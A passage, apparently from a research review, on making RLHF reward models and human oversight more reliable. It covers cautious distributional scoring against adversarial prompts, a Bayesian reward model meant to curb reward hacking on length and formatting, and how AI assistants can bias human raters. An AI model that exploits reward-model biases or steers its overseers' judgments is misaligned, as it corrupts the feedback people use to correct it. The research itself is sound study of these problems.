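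The researchers then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so for 32% when it used average values, but for 13% when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. The benefit therefore came from being cautious about answers whose value was uncertain. With this cautious scoring, the model judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

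This method reports uncertainty but doesn't remove a bias. A wide distribution could mean that overseers have different values or that they saw different suggestions. A suggestion that biases all overseers in the same direction might not widen the distribution, so the method could miss it.

### Removing a bias without naming it

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove biases that nobody has identified. Their reward model gives each response a strength on each of many factors, and no strength can be negative. The reward is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by a weight that is the same for all responses. For example, a response with strengths of 2, 1 and 3 gets a reward of 2.5 if the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. The third factor, which might be length, has no effect on the reward because its weight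 is 0.

The strengths and weights are latent. Their priors favour values near zero, so the model tends to keep only the factors it needs to explain people's choices. Computing the exact Bayesian posterior would be too hard, so Duan and colleagues use variational inference to approximate it with a simpler distribution. They train a neural network to produce distributions that predict the choices well without moving too far from the priors.

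They tested the model on comparisons in which someone had deliberately made the worse response longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for theirs. On new comparisons of the kind it had trained on, their model picked the preferred response 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard one.

Two experts also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which AI had written them. They preferred the AI trained with the new reward model 51% of the time and the original AI 31% of the time. But the original AI had not had this extra training, so the result doesn't show that training with a standard reward model would have been worse.

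The lower correlation with length suggests that the method can remove part of a bias without anyone pointing it out. But the method has no variable for the overseer, so it can't show why people chose the longer answers. If an interface's suggestions drove most of the choices and usually favoured a certain style, a factor for that style would explain the data well and keep its weight. If only a few overseers cared about something, such as whether an answer suits people with a disability, the priors might remove it along with the biases.

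### Combining human and AI raters

Developers can combine AI and human raters so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. One way is to give each item to whichever is likely to judge it better. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 60% of items. It gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest, while people get 75% of both kinds right. The AI alone would be right 81% of the time. Giving people the items it was unsure about would raise overall accuracy to 87%. The improvement disappears if people find the same items hard, or if the AI is often confident when it is wrong.

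Questions of value are harder to divide up this way. Something is a human value only if people hold it, so an AI rater's answer is a prediction of what people would endorse. An AI that predicted a panel's considered judgments perfectly might make the panel unnecessary, but developers would need the panel's judgments to check its predictions, especially on new kinds of question.

The other way is to give human raters an AI assistant that looks for errors or sets out arguments. The assistant's advice can bias raters just as the original suggestion did. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and the interface's suggestion and the assistant both favour A, each adding 1 to the log-odds that a rater chooses it. Raters would choose A 73% of the time with the suggestion alone and 88% of the time with both. The assistant is most likely to reinforce the suggestion in this way when it is similar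 to the AI that made it, because the two will often make the same mistakes.

Help for raters may also fail to make them more accurate, as with the AI-written checking questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Their earlier study suggests that giving raters arguments for both answers may work better when the model is wrong.

An AI's help can influence overseers even when its verdict is hidden. In Li and colleagues' diabetes experiment, one kind of help highlighted the details that had most influenced the AI's prediction, without revealing the prediction. This appeared to redirect the attention of intuitive decision makers more than that of reflective ones, so a single correction for the assistant's influence would not suit every overseer. A developer could measure this influence by randomly varying whether overseers get help and which answer it favours. They would still need items with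 known answers to learn whether the help makes overseers more accurate or only brings them closer to the AI.
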